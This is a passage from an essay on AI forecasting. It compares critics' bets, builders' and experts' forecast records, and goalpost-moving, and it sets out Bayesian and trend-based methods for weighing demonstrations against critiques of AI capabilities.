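### What the odds reveal

The formula for how sure Larry must be that his gun is empty also works for bets. A critic who stakes *a* to win *b* comes out ahead on average only if their chance of winning is greater than *a*/(*a* + *b*), so the odds determine how confident they must be for the bet to make sense.

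| Critic | What the critic bets will not happen | Deadline | Stakes | To win | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marcus | AI can do eight of the ten tasks | End of 2027 | $2,000 | $20,000 | 9% |
| Daniel Litt | AI can write number theory papers good enough for a top journal | 2030 | $750 | $250 | 75% |
| Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho | US output per person grows at least 15% in a year | End of 2033 | $240,000 | $60,000 | 80% |

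Readers can infer very little about Marcus's beliefs from his odds, as he and Brundage warned. The odds do show that Brundage was extremely confident, since he needed a 91% chance of winning. Both men promised to donate their stakes whatever happened, so the result decides only who chooses the charity, and Marcus is mostly risking his reputation.

Moll and Ho are risking much more, and their bet needs less interpretation because a published statistic will largely settle it. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms they agreed with the philosopher William MacAskill and two others. But growth is an indirect measure of what AI can do. A very capable system might still fail to produce 15% growth if laws, factories or customers were slow to adapt.

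Litt, of the University of Toronto, made his bet in March 2025 with Tamay Besiroglu, an AI researcher, and conceded in August 2026, over three years early. No AI had yet written a paper that met the terms, but after OpenAI announced solutions to ten open problems, he expected one very soon. In Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills*, he said that he had expected slower progress and had thought that a model able to write one such paper could write any of them. The models still lacked many of the skills mathematicians use, but they could often do without them. Kocijan and colleagues had similarly concluded from the Winograd schemas that a machine need not do a task the way people do.

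A critic can also make a prediction without finding anyone to bet with, but it needs a date and a clear standard. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called the model impressive and suspected that it would have "loads of problems" with open-ended tasks in the real world. He may well be right, but his prediction can't be scored, because any large system has problems and he did not say how few would prove him wrong.

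### Do critics move the goalposts?

People who build AI often complain that critics stop counting an ability as intelligence as soon as a machine has it, a pattern known as the AI effect. Chess was once a standard example of intelligent behaviour, but after computers mastered it, many people called it mere calculation. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet*, Scott Alexander describes a related cycle in which somebody demonstrates an amazing new AI, then somebody else, usually Marcus, shows that it fails at trivial tasks and argues that those are the ones that require true intelligence.

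Critics can reasonably argue that a machine's success can reveal a fault in the test. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that a system has common sense. A system with common sense would pass a test 95% of the time, and the listener believes that one without it would pass only 2% of the time. A pass then raises the listener's estimate to 84%. If the listener learns that a system without common sense would pass 60% of the time, the same pass raises the estimate only to 15%.

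The critic does need evidence of the fault, though, such as 37 Winograd sentences that a program could solve by word association. A machine's passing the test is not evidence that the test is bad, because a critic who reasoned this way could never discover that a machine has common sense.

A good way to tell an honest revision from an evasion is to look up what the critic said before the machine passed. In February 2011 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter warned Davis by email that engineers would solve Winograd's challenge with clever tricks "without solving the problem of understanding whatsoever", so he was not changing his standard when he was unimpressed in 2019. ARC Prize is in the same position with the third version of its benchmark. The designers of the Winograd challenge did change their minds about what a pass meant, but they admitted it, explained why, and named the people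 who had warned them. It is fair to give their next test less weight until others have tried to break it.

Marcus's case is less clear. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* accuses him of helping to develop one definition of AGI and then switching to the ten tasks, several of which look more like superintelligence. He published the tasks about 20 months before Astra, so he did not invent them to exclude it. But a critic with two standards can always appeal to the harder one. Marcus could avoid the suspicion of doing this by saying now what he would conclude if an AI met the definition but failed the bet.

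A critic can also abuse the rule by announcing in advance that no test will ever count. *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that even a score of 100% on ARC-AGI-2 would not show that a system was AGI. That is a fair claim about proof, and the post made it early enough. But the post also uses the low scores of earlier GPT models as evidence that progress was not general. High scores must then count as evidence of general progress.

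Probability theory determines how strong that evidence must be. A critic's current estimate must equal the average of their estimates after a pass and after a failure, weighted by the probability of each. Suppose a critic gives a method a 30% chance of leading to general intelligence, would lower this to 20% if it failed a test, and thinks it has a 25% chance of passing. Then a pass must raise the estimate to 60%, because 0.25 × 60% + 0.75 × 20% = 30%. If the critic publishes these numbers before the test, anyone can check afterwards whether the critic kept to them.

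Builders should make the same commitment. After Astra's release, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally agreed. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither gave a definition, a test or a threshold, and that no test of AGI is generally accepted. The AI researcher Toby Walsh told Information Age (*OpenAI says the AGI era is here*) that there will probably never be a single test. If so, a builder who claims AGI has to say which tests would show it and which results would show the claim was premature.

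## Have builders forecast better than critics?

The most defensible version of the "built nothing" argument is that people who have never built an AI system are poor judges of what AI will do next. Forecasts since 2022 only partly support this. The heads of AI companies came fairly close, but researchers who publish at leading AI conferences, many of whom are builders, were off by decades on mathematics. Nobody seems to have scored critics' forecasts as a group, so the evidence about them is limited to a few individuals' predictions.

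### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants were either experts on subjects such as AI, climate change and pandemics, or superforecasters, who have a proven record of accurate forecasts on general questions. They had incentives to be accurate and to argue persuasively. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, including four about AI. The table shows the probability each group had given to what happened, as reported in the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

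| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long passages) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| A gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts were less wrong on all four questions. All four depended on whether language models would improve faster than expected, so the results are closer to a single observation, with a likelihood ratio of between two and four in the experts' favour. Multiplying the ratios for the four questions would give about 65, but that treats the questions as independent.

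Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. The best and worst groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The experts' optimism didn't help them with green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Experts expected machines to be capturing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Experts seem to have expected more progress than superforecasters in both fields, and AI happened to be the field where that was right.

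Both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public. But the typical participant did no better than two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. These formulas were hard to beat because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

The tournament is only indirect evidence about builders, since someone can be an expert on AI without having built any.

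### Forecasting 2025 from close by

The AI Digest, a website about AI progress, invited people to forecast what would happen in 2025. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that helped analyse the answers, 421 people took part, most of whom had heard about it on X or through the website's newsletter. Nearly three-quarters had professional or academic experience of AI, usually no more than five years. Half expected that by 2030 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, which made them far more bullish than the public.

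| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

These are good forecasts, particularly for FrontierMath, although OpenAI's o3 raised the best score there to 24% while the survey was open. Only the Cybench forecast was far off. Some forecasters had argued from the difficulty of the tasks instead of extending the trend in scores, and others thought companies would be reluctant to publish results that made their models look dangerous. The forecast for SWE-bench Verified was too high, perhaps partly because of faulty tests that OpenAI later found in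 the benchmark.

The forecasters did worse on revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of the year, but the figure was $30.4 billion. The organisers had given them an out-of-date starting point of $4.7 billion, when the correct figure was about $6.4 billion. But many of the forecasters expected revenue to triple at most, which would have brought even the correct figure to only $19 billion.

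People who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast higher benchmark scores over the following twelve months than the others did, but their forecasts were no more accurate.

### The LEAP panel

The Forecasting Research Institute began a larger study in 2025, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which asks the same people new questions every month for three years. The panel includes 339 experts (AI scientists, industry staff, economists and policy researchers), along with superforecasters and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that nearly all the panel's forecasts fell far short of what the heads of AI companies predicted.

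The few questions with known answers suggest the panel was too cautious. In late 2025 the median expert thought the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute acknowledges in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that this section had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. Each problem is worth nearly seven percentage points, but even four correct solutions would have been well above the forecast for 2026.

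The writer Benjamin Todd joined the panel that August and later published some of its forecasts, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026).

| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, higher than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Length of software task AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
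| Share of work tasks done with AI, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July, by Todd's count |

Most forecasters did correctly expect that AI would have no large effect on employment or economic growth by now.

The panel also provides the most direct evidence on whether building AI helps people forecast it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) found no systematic differences between the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy professionals. If building AI made people much better at forecasting it, the computer scientists and industry professionals should have stood out. The best builders on the panel may still be better forecasters than everyone else, because a group's average can hide individual differences.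 The institute hopes to identify its most accurate panellists as more questions resolve.

### When researchers expected AI to solve a famous problem

The largest group of builders to make forecasts is the AI researchers whom AI Impacts surveys. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, surveyed 2,778 people in October 2023, all of whom had published at leading AI venues. VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* reported that they expected AI to be able to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in 27 years, or about 2050. They expected AI to need 22 years to prove theorems worth publishing in a top journal.

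By the next survey, in December 2024, researchers' median forecast for when AI would solve one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems had slipped to about 2054, according to Todd. OpenAI's model solved one in September 2026, the problem about the equations of fluid flow. The forecast was about 28 years too late, and it had moved in the wrong direction during a year when models got much better at mathematics.

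A median date of 2054 means that the typical researcher thought there was a 50% chance of a solution by then, which left some chance of one by 2026. If the chance was the same in each year that began without a solution, it was about 4.5% over the first two years. The LEAP experts' median was a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to, by 2040, which on the same assumption is about 6% in the first year. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes how much those experts disagreed, with a quarter of them at 81% or more and another quarter at 30% or less. Most of these people were surprised, but they made many other forecasts too, and events with a 5% chance sometimes happen.

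The researchers' answers also depended heavily on the wording. In 2023 they gave an even chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When asked about automating every occupation, they gave 2116 as the date for an even chance. The two questions differ slightly, but a 69-year gap suggests that many respondents had no settled view.

A common worry about such surveys is that optimists are more likely to reply. If that happened here, the forecasts of researchers as a whole would have been even less accurate on mathematics.

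These researchers build AI systems and still made a very large error, perhaps because most of them work on narrow problems and had no special knowledge of mathematics or of what the leading companies were about to release.

### Schmidt's forecast and Marcus's reply

In July 2025, on the podcast *Moonshots EP 183*, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt described a "San Francisco consensus" that AI would produce world-class mathematicians and programmers within a year or two. Schmidt himself thought it likely that AI-based "world-class mathematicians" would emerge within one year and programmers within one or two, as quoted in *2025 in AI predictions*, a collection of forecasts on LessWrong. According to Todd, Marcus called the mathematics forecast "pure fantasy".

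Schmidt's one-year deadline passed in July 2026. A model had disproved Erdős's conjecture about unit distances in May, and several AI systems got perfect scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July. By mid-August, Planned Obsolescence counted more than a dozen open questions that AI agents had recently settled. Some people still doubted that the agents could explain their results well enough to write the papers themselves, as a world-class mathematician can. The Millennium problem was solved in September and OpenAI released its papers on 372 open problems in October, so Schmidt was right, or at worst a few months early.

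Not long ago, the idea of AI solving Millennium problems would have sounded far-fetched to most people. Aaronson (2026) recalls in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* that twenty years ago even his most sceptical colleagues in computer science would have agreed that it would be time to panic if AI solved them.

Schmidt also thought that progress would spread, because so much else depends on mathematics and programming, but that is harder to judge. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results, though he was sure that some would come once mathematicians had understood the ideas. Marcus (2026), in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao*, accepted that OpenAI's system might be a real step towards AGI, but said it might also be a clever use of Lean and artificial training data that would not work outside mathematics. His doubt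 is reasonable, but it does not justify the phrase "pure fantasy", since Schmidt's forecast was about mathematics.

One forecast is weak evidence about either man. People remember this one because it came true, but other optimists were wrong about the same subject. *2025 in AI predictions* includes a forecast that gave a 60% chance of one of OpenAI's o-series models solving a Millennium problem in 2025. Marcus did better when he predicted that no single system would manage more than four of the ten tasks in his bet with Brundage by the end of 2025. He seems to have judged the breadth of the models' abilities well but badly underestimated how good they could get at one subject.

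### Were company leaders right, or just less wrong?

Todd compared 18 months of AI progress with what various groups had predicted. In his judgement, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts came closer but still underestimated it. He thinks company leaders were the only group to overestimate it, and only slightly. He suggests that reading a company leader's "within six months" as "within six to 18 months" would have worked well.

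Todd did not formally score the leaders' forecasts, and could hardly have done so, because they seldom attach probabilities to what they say. He also had a stake in the answer, because he had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility. But he is open about his own failures, and describes as "woefully off" his estimate of a 7% chance that AI would solve a famous open problem by the end of 2027.

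Other assessments of the leaders' forecasts were much harsher. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists five settled predictions, and only the one about a gold medal at the mathematical olympiad came true. The failures include Elon Musk's statement that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025, and a prediction by Sam Altman of OpenAI that AI agents would join the workforce that year. *2025 in AI predictions* also found that most of the forecasts it graded were too optimistic, but it warns that people who make striking near-term predictions tend to be those who expect a lot from AI.

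These verdicts conflict mainly because the graders used different rules. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months (Fore 2025, *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming*). Seven months later Redwood Research concluded in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* that this was probably not true even inside Anthropic. In a securities filing of October 2026, Anthropic put its share at over 90% for September. A pass-or-fail grader would count Amodei's forecast as a miss, while one who measured the delay would find it off by up to a year for his own company, a small error compared with the researchers' 28 years. The forecast may well still be wrong for code in general.

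Measuring how late a prediction came true is more useful to a forecaster, who can correct for a source that is usually a year early. Someone who has to act by the predicted date, such as a manager deciding whether to hire programmers this spring, is better served by the pass-or-fail rule.

The AI Futures Project, whose members wrote *AI 2027*, estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the speed in the scenario. In July 2026 it raised the estimate to about 75%, a pace at which something expected in 12 months takes 16. But the scenario underestimated revenue. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, and Todd puts Anthropic at around $65 billion.

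Planned Obsolescence published a more careful set of forecasts in January 2026. For each of five kinds of task, its author chose one milestone with about an 80% chance of arriving by the end of the year and a harder one with about a 20% chance. By mid-August AI had clearly reached two of the easier milestones, probably a third, and arguably one of the harder ones, a publishable mathematics paper. The author thought milestones were arriving 30–50% faster than expected. But the probabilities imply about four easier milestones and one harder one by the end of December, so the final total may be close to the forecast.

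### The longer record

Before 2022, builders were usually the ones who expected too much. They predicted machine translation decades too early and driverless cars, in some cases, a few years too early. Marcus's *Nobel Prizes and The AI Hype Hall of Fame* cites the deep-learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would obviously outdo them within five years. It also cites Musk's confident prediction in 2019 that Tesla would have driverless taxis the following year. Marcus picked these examples to make builders look foolish, so they can't be used to estimate how often builders were right. But Hinton knew as much about neural networks as anyone alive, and he evidently still could not predict how hospitals would use them.

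In *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala gathered 95 published predictions of when human-level AI would arrive and compared those by experts with those by non-experts. They could not tell the two sets apart. Both groups most often chose a date 15 to 25 years ahead, as did people whose predictions had already failed.

This is good evidence that expertise had not led people to a distinctive view. It cannot show which group was more accurate, because most of the predicted dates had not yet arrived, and many still haven't. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a poll with the same limitation. The median respondent gave an even chance of human-level machines by 2040–2050 and a 90% chance by 2075.

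### Why did the leaders come closer?

Company leaders had seen models that nobody outside could use yet. This should help them most with short-term forecasts about their own products, such as Amodei's forecast about code. His forecast was still too early, perhaps because people inside a company can misread what they see, just as the programmers in METR's trial thought AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down.

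On mathematics, inside knowledge probably did matter. In January 2025 the head of Google DeepMind said that his company and a group of mathematicians were close to solving a Millennium problem, and might do so within a year or 18 months. He turned out to mean the one about fluid flow. LEAP panellists who gave a high chance of success often cited this statement, while those who gave a low one tended to ignore it or dismiss it as corporate talk. OpenAI, rather than DeepMind, solved the problem about 20 months after he spoke. His statement was therefore useful evidence, and people who had never built anything could have used it. Access to unreleased results is also a different advantage from experience of building, since an accountant at an AI company may have only the access.

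The panellists who dismissed the statement did so because company leaders need investors and recruits, which gives them a motive to promise a lot. A reader commenting on Todd's earlier essay, *The case for AGI by 2030*, argued that these incentives make leaders' statements a "weak data point", and recommended surveys of experts and superforecasters instead. Following that advice would have made a listener's forecasts worse in 2025 and 2026, but it would have been very good advice in 1954, when Dostert was looking for funding and predicted useful machine translation within five years.

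Permanent optimists look like good judges whenever progress is fast. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a good judge predicts rapid progress before 60% of the periods when it happens and before 10% of those when it doesn't, while a permanent optimist predicts it 95% of the time regardless. If a leader predicts rapid progress and is right, the likelihood ratio in favor of a good judge is 0.60 divided by 0.95, or about 0.63. A listener who initially thought the leader equally likely to be either should now be only 39% confident that the leader is a good judge. If the leader then predicts a slowdown and is right again, the ratio is 0.90 divided by 0.05, or 18, and the listener's confidence rises to 92%. A single fast period therefore can't settle the question, however many milestones it contains. The same reasoning applies to critics in a slow period such as the 1970s, when anyone who always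 said that AI was overhyped would have had a very good record.

Much of the leaders' advantage could also have come from expecting the trend to continue, which takes no experience of building. Todd says that in early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old rate and the new one. He had also misread how benchmark scores rise. If a score starts at 2% and doubles every six months, it reaches 32% after two years. Adding two points every six months, as the first rise from 2% to 4% might suggest, gives only 10%. By the end of 2025 Todd had corrected both mistakes, and he says his forecasts improved.

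Kokotajlo, who had a background in philosophy and did not yet work at an AI company, made the most striking forecast by trend-following. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he wrote a year-by-year story of AI up to 2026. Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, went through it with him. He correctly predicted the excitement over chatbots in 2023, the American restrictions on selling chips to China (though he dated them two years too late), and the shift from making models bigger to letting them work for longer before answering. He told Collier that he had extended existing trends and kept asking what the obvious next step was, and that he had been lucky with the exact years. He was wrong to expect a flood of AI propaganda that would split the internet along political lines, and he thought new chip factories would open sooner than they did.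 His successes are impressive, but the essay became famous partly because it held up, and there must be many others from 2021 that nobody rereads.

The evidence is clearest against the claim that only builders can forecast AI. Kokotajlo's essay, the survey researchers' error about mathematics and the similar forecasts of builders and economists on the LEAP panel show that it is false. It is much harder to say how much of the company leaders' success came from what they had seen, from following the trend, or from an optimism that happened to suit the period. To find out, somebody would have to ask staff at AI companies, outside builders and critics for probabilities on the same questions, and keep asking until progress had slowed at least once.

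Even then, a good short-term record might not carry over to longer forecasts. In the 2022 tournament, people's accuracy on the settled questions was almost uncorrelated with their views about the risks of the coming century. The tournament's next large group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether AGI will exist by then, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom will judge. The superforecasters gave it a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

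## How should a forecaster combine a demonstration with a critique?

A forecaster can combine a demonstration with a critique by working out which question each one addresses, then estimating how likely the critique is to be sound and how easily the demonstration could have happened if it were. The arithmetic is simple, but choosing the numbers is hard, and the one that often matters most depends on how carefully someone checked the demonstration.

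### Four questions instead of one

Suppose a company says that its AI system can run a small café, and a critic replies that no language model ever will. The critic might build on the philosopher Toby Ord's point in the interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*. AI improved quickly at mathematics and programming because a computer can check the answers, so a model can try a problem repeatedly and learn from what worked. To learn to run cafés this way, a model would first have to run 100,000 unprofitable ones. Ord offers this as a reason why AGI could be more than a decade away, but the critic treats it as proof that the method can't work.

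"Will AI run cafés?" is really four questions, and different evidence bears on each.

| Question | Most useful evidence |
|---|---|
| Can it be done at all? | One genuine instance, or a theorem whose assumptions hold |
| Can this method do it? | A checked demonstration that uses the method, or a critique of the method |
| By what date? | A trend in comparable measurements, and what drives it |
| Will it be reliable and cheap enough to use? | Failure rates and costs from ordinary use |

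People already run cafés, so the task is possible for at least one kind of physical system. The critic disputes whether this method can do it. A good demonstration could settle that, but would provide little evidence about when cafés will start buying the system.

Ord warns against forecasting what AI *could* do as if it were what AI *will* do. He compares a brilliant new system to an exceptionally bright graduate, who still lacks experience, contacts and other people's trust. He thinks the gap between superintelligence and competence in a senior job could last anywhere from six months to 20 years, depending on the job.

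### Discounting the critique

Ord helped to work out how to treat a possibly flawed argument long before the current disputes about AI. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, discuss scientific reports on possible catastrophes, such as a particle accelerator destroying the Earth. If a report puts the risk at one in a billion, that is the risk *provided the report's argument is sound*. Let X be the event and A the claim that the argument is sound. Then

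$$P(X) = P(X \mid A)\,P(A) + P(X \mid \text{not } A)\,P(\text{not } A)$$

In one example, a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The report's argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and if it is, the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening. The total risk is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

An argument that something is impossible makes P(X | A) zero. P(X) can still be above zero, because the argument may be wrong.

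Ord and colleagues look for errors in an argument's theory, model and calculations. Lord Kelvin estimated the Earth's age at 20 to 40 million years because his theory left out heat from radioactivity, which nobody yet knew about. The designers of a 1954 American nuclear bomb had an adequate theory, but their model left out one reaction, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted four to eight. In arguments about AI, the model is often the weak point. LeCun's formula for compounding errors, for instance, is algebraically correct but assumes that a system never fixes a mistake.

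Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 70% chance that the café critic's argument is sound. If it is flawed, the forecaster gives the method a 40% chance of being able to run a café, since a bad argument can still have a true conclusion. The chance that the capability is real is then

$$0.7 \times 0 + 0.3 \times 0.4 = 0.12$$

or 12%. A second, independent argument that was equally good would reduce this to 3.6%, because the capability could be real only if both arguments were flawed. But if the second argument relied on the same doubtful assumption as the first, the chance would stay close to 12%.

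The same discount applies to confident builders. A builder's argument might imply a 95% chance of success. If there is a 20% chance that the argument is flawed, and success would be only 30% likely in that case, the overall chance of success is 82%.

### Adding the demonstration

The company now shows its system running a café at a profit for a month. Suppose there was an 80% chance of seeing a demonstration this good if the capability is real, and a 4% chance if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is 20. Bayes' rule then gives

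$$\frac{0.12 \times 0.8}{0.12 \times 0.8 + 0.88 \times 0.04} \approx 0.73$$

The next table also shows what happens if the demonstration is only twice as likely when the capability is real.

| Possibility | Before the demonstration | After, if 20 times likelier (0.8 against 0.04) | After, if twice as likely (0.8 against 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The critique is sound | 70% | 21% | 63% |
| The critique is flawed, but the system still can't do it | 18% | 5% | 16% |
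| The system can do it | 12% | 73% | 21% |

Outside checking alone could account for the difference between the last two columns. Suppose a company without the capability would have a 40% chance of producing a convincing video, perhaps because its staff quietly corrected the orders or it filmed ten cafés and showed the best one. If outside inspectors chose the café, watched for the whole month and could catch nine in ten false demonstrations, that chance would fall to 4%.

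Arguing about the critique would help much less than inspecting the demonstration. If someone found a weakness that lowered the critique's chance of being sound from 70% to 50%, the probability that the capability is real would still be only 33% with the video unchecked. If the critique's chance stayed at 70%, that probability would rise above 50% once the video passed an inspection that catches about three-quarters of false demonstrations.

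The forecaster should also lower the estimate when an expected demonstration doesn't appear. Suppose the forecaster thinks there is a 12% chance that the capability exists, and an 80% chance that it would have produced a checked demonstration by now if it did. If none has appeared, the 12% falls to about 3%.

None of this works for someone who is completely certain that the critique is sound, because they start with a probability of zero, and multiplying zero by any likelihood ratio gives zero.

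### Can a trend supply the date?

One month in a café doesn't show how fast the system is improving. To estimate that, forecasters often use METR's measurements of the length of tasks that models can complete, which has doubled roughly every five to seven months for leading models since 2019. If leading models could do 30-hour tasks today, six more doublings at that rate would take two and a half to three and a half years and bring them to tasks that take a person about a year of work.

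Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-shaped curve, which rises steeply and then flattens, to the same data. They found that the steepest point had passed in June 2025, so progress might soon level off. To explain this, they proposed that progress comes from a series of breakthroughs that each run out. In their account, training models to reason before answering had taken over as gains from larger models slowed, and exponential growth would end without another breakthrough.

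The Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026) reports that new models from OpenAI and Anthropic came out the same day and stayed on the exponential trend, and says they "effectively" debunked Ge and colleagues' paper. The new models were evidence against a plateau in early 2026, but "debunked" is slightly too strong, because Ge and colleagues had said that the data could not rule out either curve and that continued exponential growth was plausible.

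Early data can't easily distinguish exponential growth from growth that levels off. A quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every year reaches 8 after three years and 1,024 after ten. One that starts the same way but has a ceiling of 100 reaches about 7.5 after three years and 91 after ten. A small measurement error in the third year would hide the difference.

In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander puts the S-curve paper first in a list of cases where people declared a trend over too early. His other examples are falling birth rates and the growth of solar power. He picked these because the trends continued, but he also cites the airspeed record, which did stop rising once nobody thought a faster kind of aircraft was worth paying for.

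People who refuse to extrapolate and trust only measured results are still extrapolating, with a flat line, if they expect next year's AI to be like this year's. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, satirizes a different misuse of evidence in *'Empiricism!' as Anti-Epistemology* (2024), where the spokesman for a Ponzi scheme tells people to ignore "elaborate, abstract, theoretical predictions" of its collapse. The scheme's returns so far may be excellent, but it pays old investors with new investors' money. If it starts with one investor and has to double in size every round, it runs out of people on Earth after 33 rounds. Someone who understands this can be sure the trend will break without knowing exactly when.

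Sceptics about AI can use the same reasoning. One of them argues in *The tables have turned on AI sceptics*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, that rapid growth in AI revenue also fits an investment bubble, or useful but narrow products that won't lead to AGI. If revenue would grow about equally fast in all these cases, its growth is weak evidence about AGI. It may still be a good predictor of next year's revenue.

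A forecaster can reasonably extend a trend a few steps ahead without a full theory of it, but needs to explain what causes the trend to extend it much further. A critic who expects the trend to break should likewise say what will cause the break and roughly when.

Even an accurate trend may measure the wrong thing. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were all about equally hard for AI. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. METR's tasks go up to about 30 hours, and nobody knows whether longer ones would be unusually hard or unusually easy. METR's measure also requires only a 50% success rate, which is far too low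 for many jobs.

Ord adds that a trend line doesn't show how far AI is from AGI. AI keeps mastering benchmarks, but it may still lack one layer of ability or ten, and nobody knows how long a task it would have to complete to count as AGI.

### Does needing a new method make AGI distant?

Critics such as Marcus and LeCun say that language models alone will not lead to AGI, and many people conclude from this that AGI must be far away. Alexander disputes that inference in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026). He asks how big the missing advance has to be and how long advances of that size usually take.

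His answer relies on Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something will last about as long again as it has lasted already. If *a* years have passed since the last big advance, one version of the rule gives the chance of another within *t* years as

$$\frac{t}{a+t}$$

This is almost the same as Laplace's rule for a run of failures. Alexander dates the transformer, the network design behind language models, to 2017, nine years before he wrote. He dates modern deep learning to 2010, sixteen years before. The formula then gives these waiting times:

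| Size of the missing advance | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|
| As big as the transformer | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| As big as deep learning | about 5 years | 16 years | 48 years |

Alexander emphasises the 25% column because its three to five years is about how long many people who believe in language models expect AGI to take. But the formula also gives a 25% chance of waiting more than 27 or 48 years.

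He also doubts that a new method would take long to put to use. The five years between the transformer and ChatGPT went mostly into building larger systems, and companies now have the computers needed for that. If progress with language models stopped, he expects companies would try the alternatives already available and carry on after a few months of confusion.

The best objection is that a thing's age doesn't determine how much longer it will last. The astrophysicist Richard Gott proposed a similar rule in 1993. The physicist Carlton Caves concludes in *Predicting future duration from present age* (2008) that "nothing licenses indiscriminate use" of it. His earlier critique, which has the same title, explains that Gott's reasoning works only for someone who doesn't know the thing's present age, and that person can't use the age to make a prediction. Anyone who does know the age also needs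 some idea of how long such things usually last. For example, the rule gives a 50-year-old an even chance of living past 100, which is absurd because we know how long people live.

We also know something about AI research. On Alexander's list, 43 years passed between the multi-layer perceptron and modern deep learning, but only seven between deep learning and the transformer. He thinks the next advance will come sooner than the rule suggests because far more people now work on AI. One could equally argue that the easier discoveries have already been made. Commenters on Astral Codex Ten objected that he was doing statistics with one data point, and that in 2018 the same rule would have predicted another transformer-sized advance within about a year. The rule also predicts only when some big advance will arrive, and that advance may not be the one AGI needs.

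These objections are good reasons to ignore the exact figure of 25%, but they don't support the claim that AGI must be distant if it needs a new method. Anyone who makes that claim also needs a reason to expect a long wait, and the seven-year gap shows that big advances sometimes come quickly.

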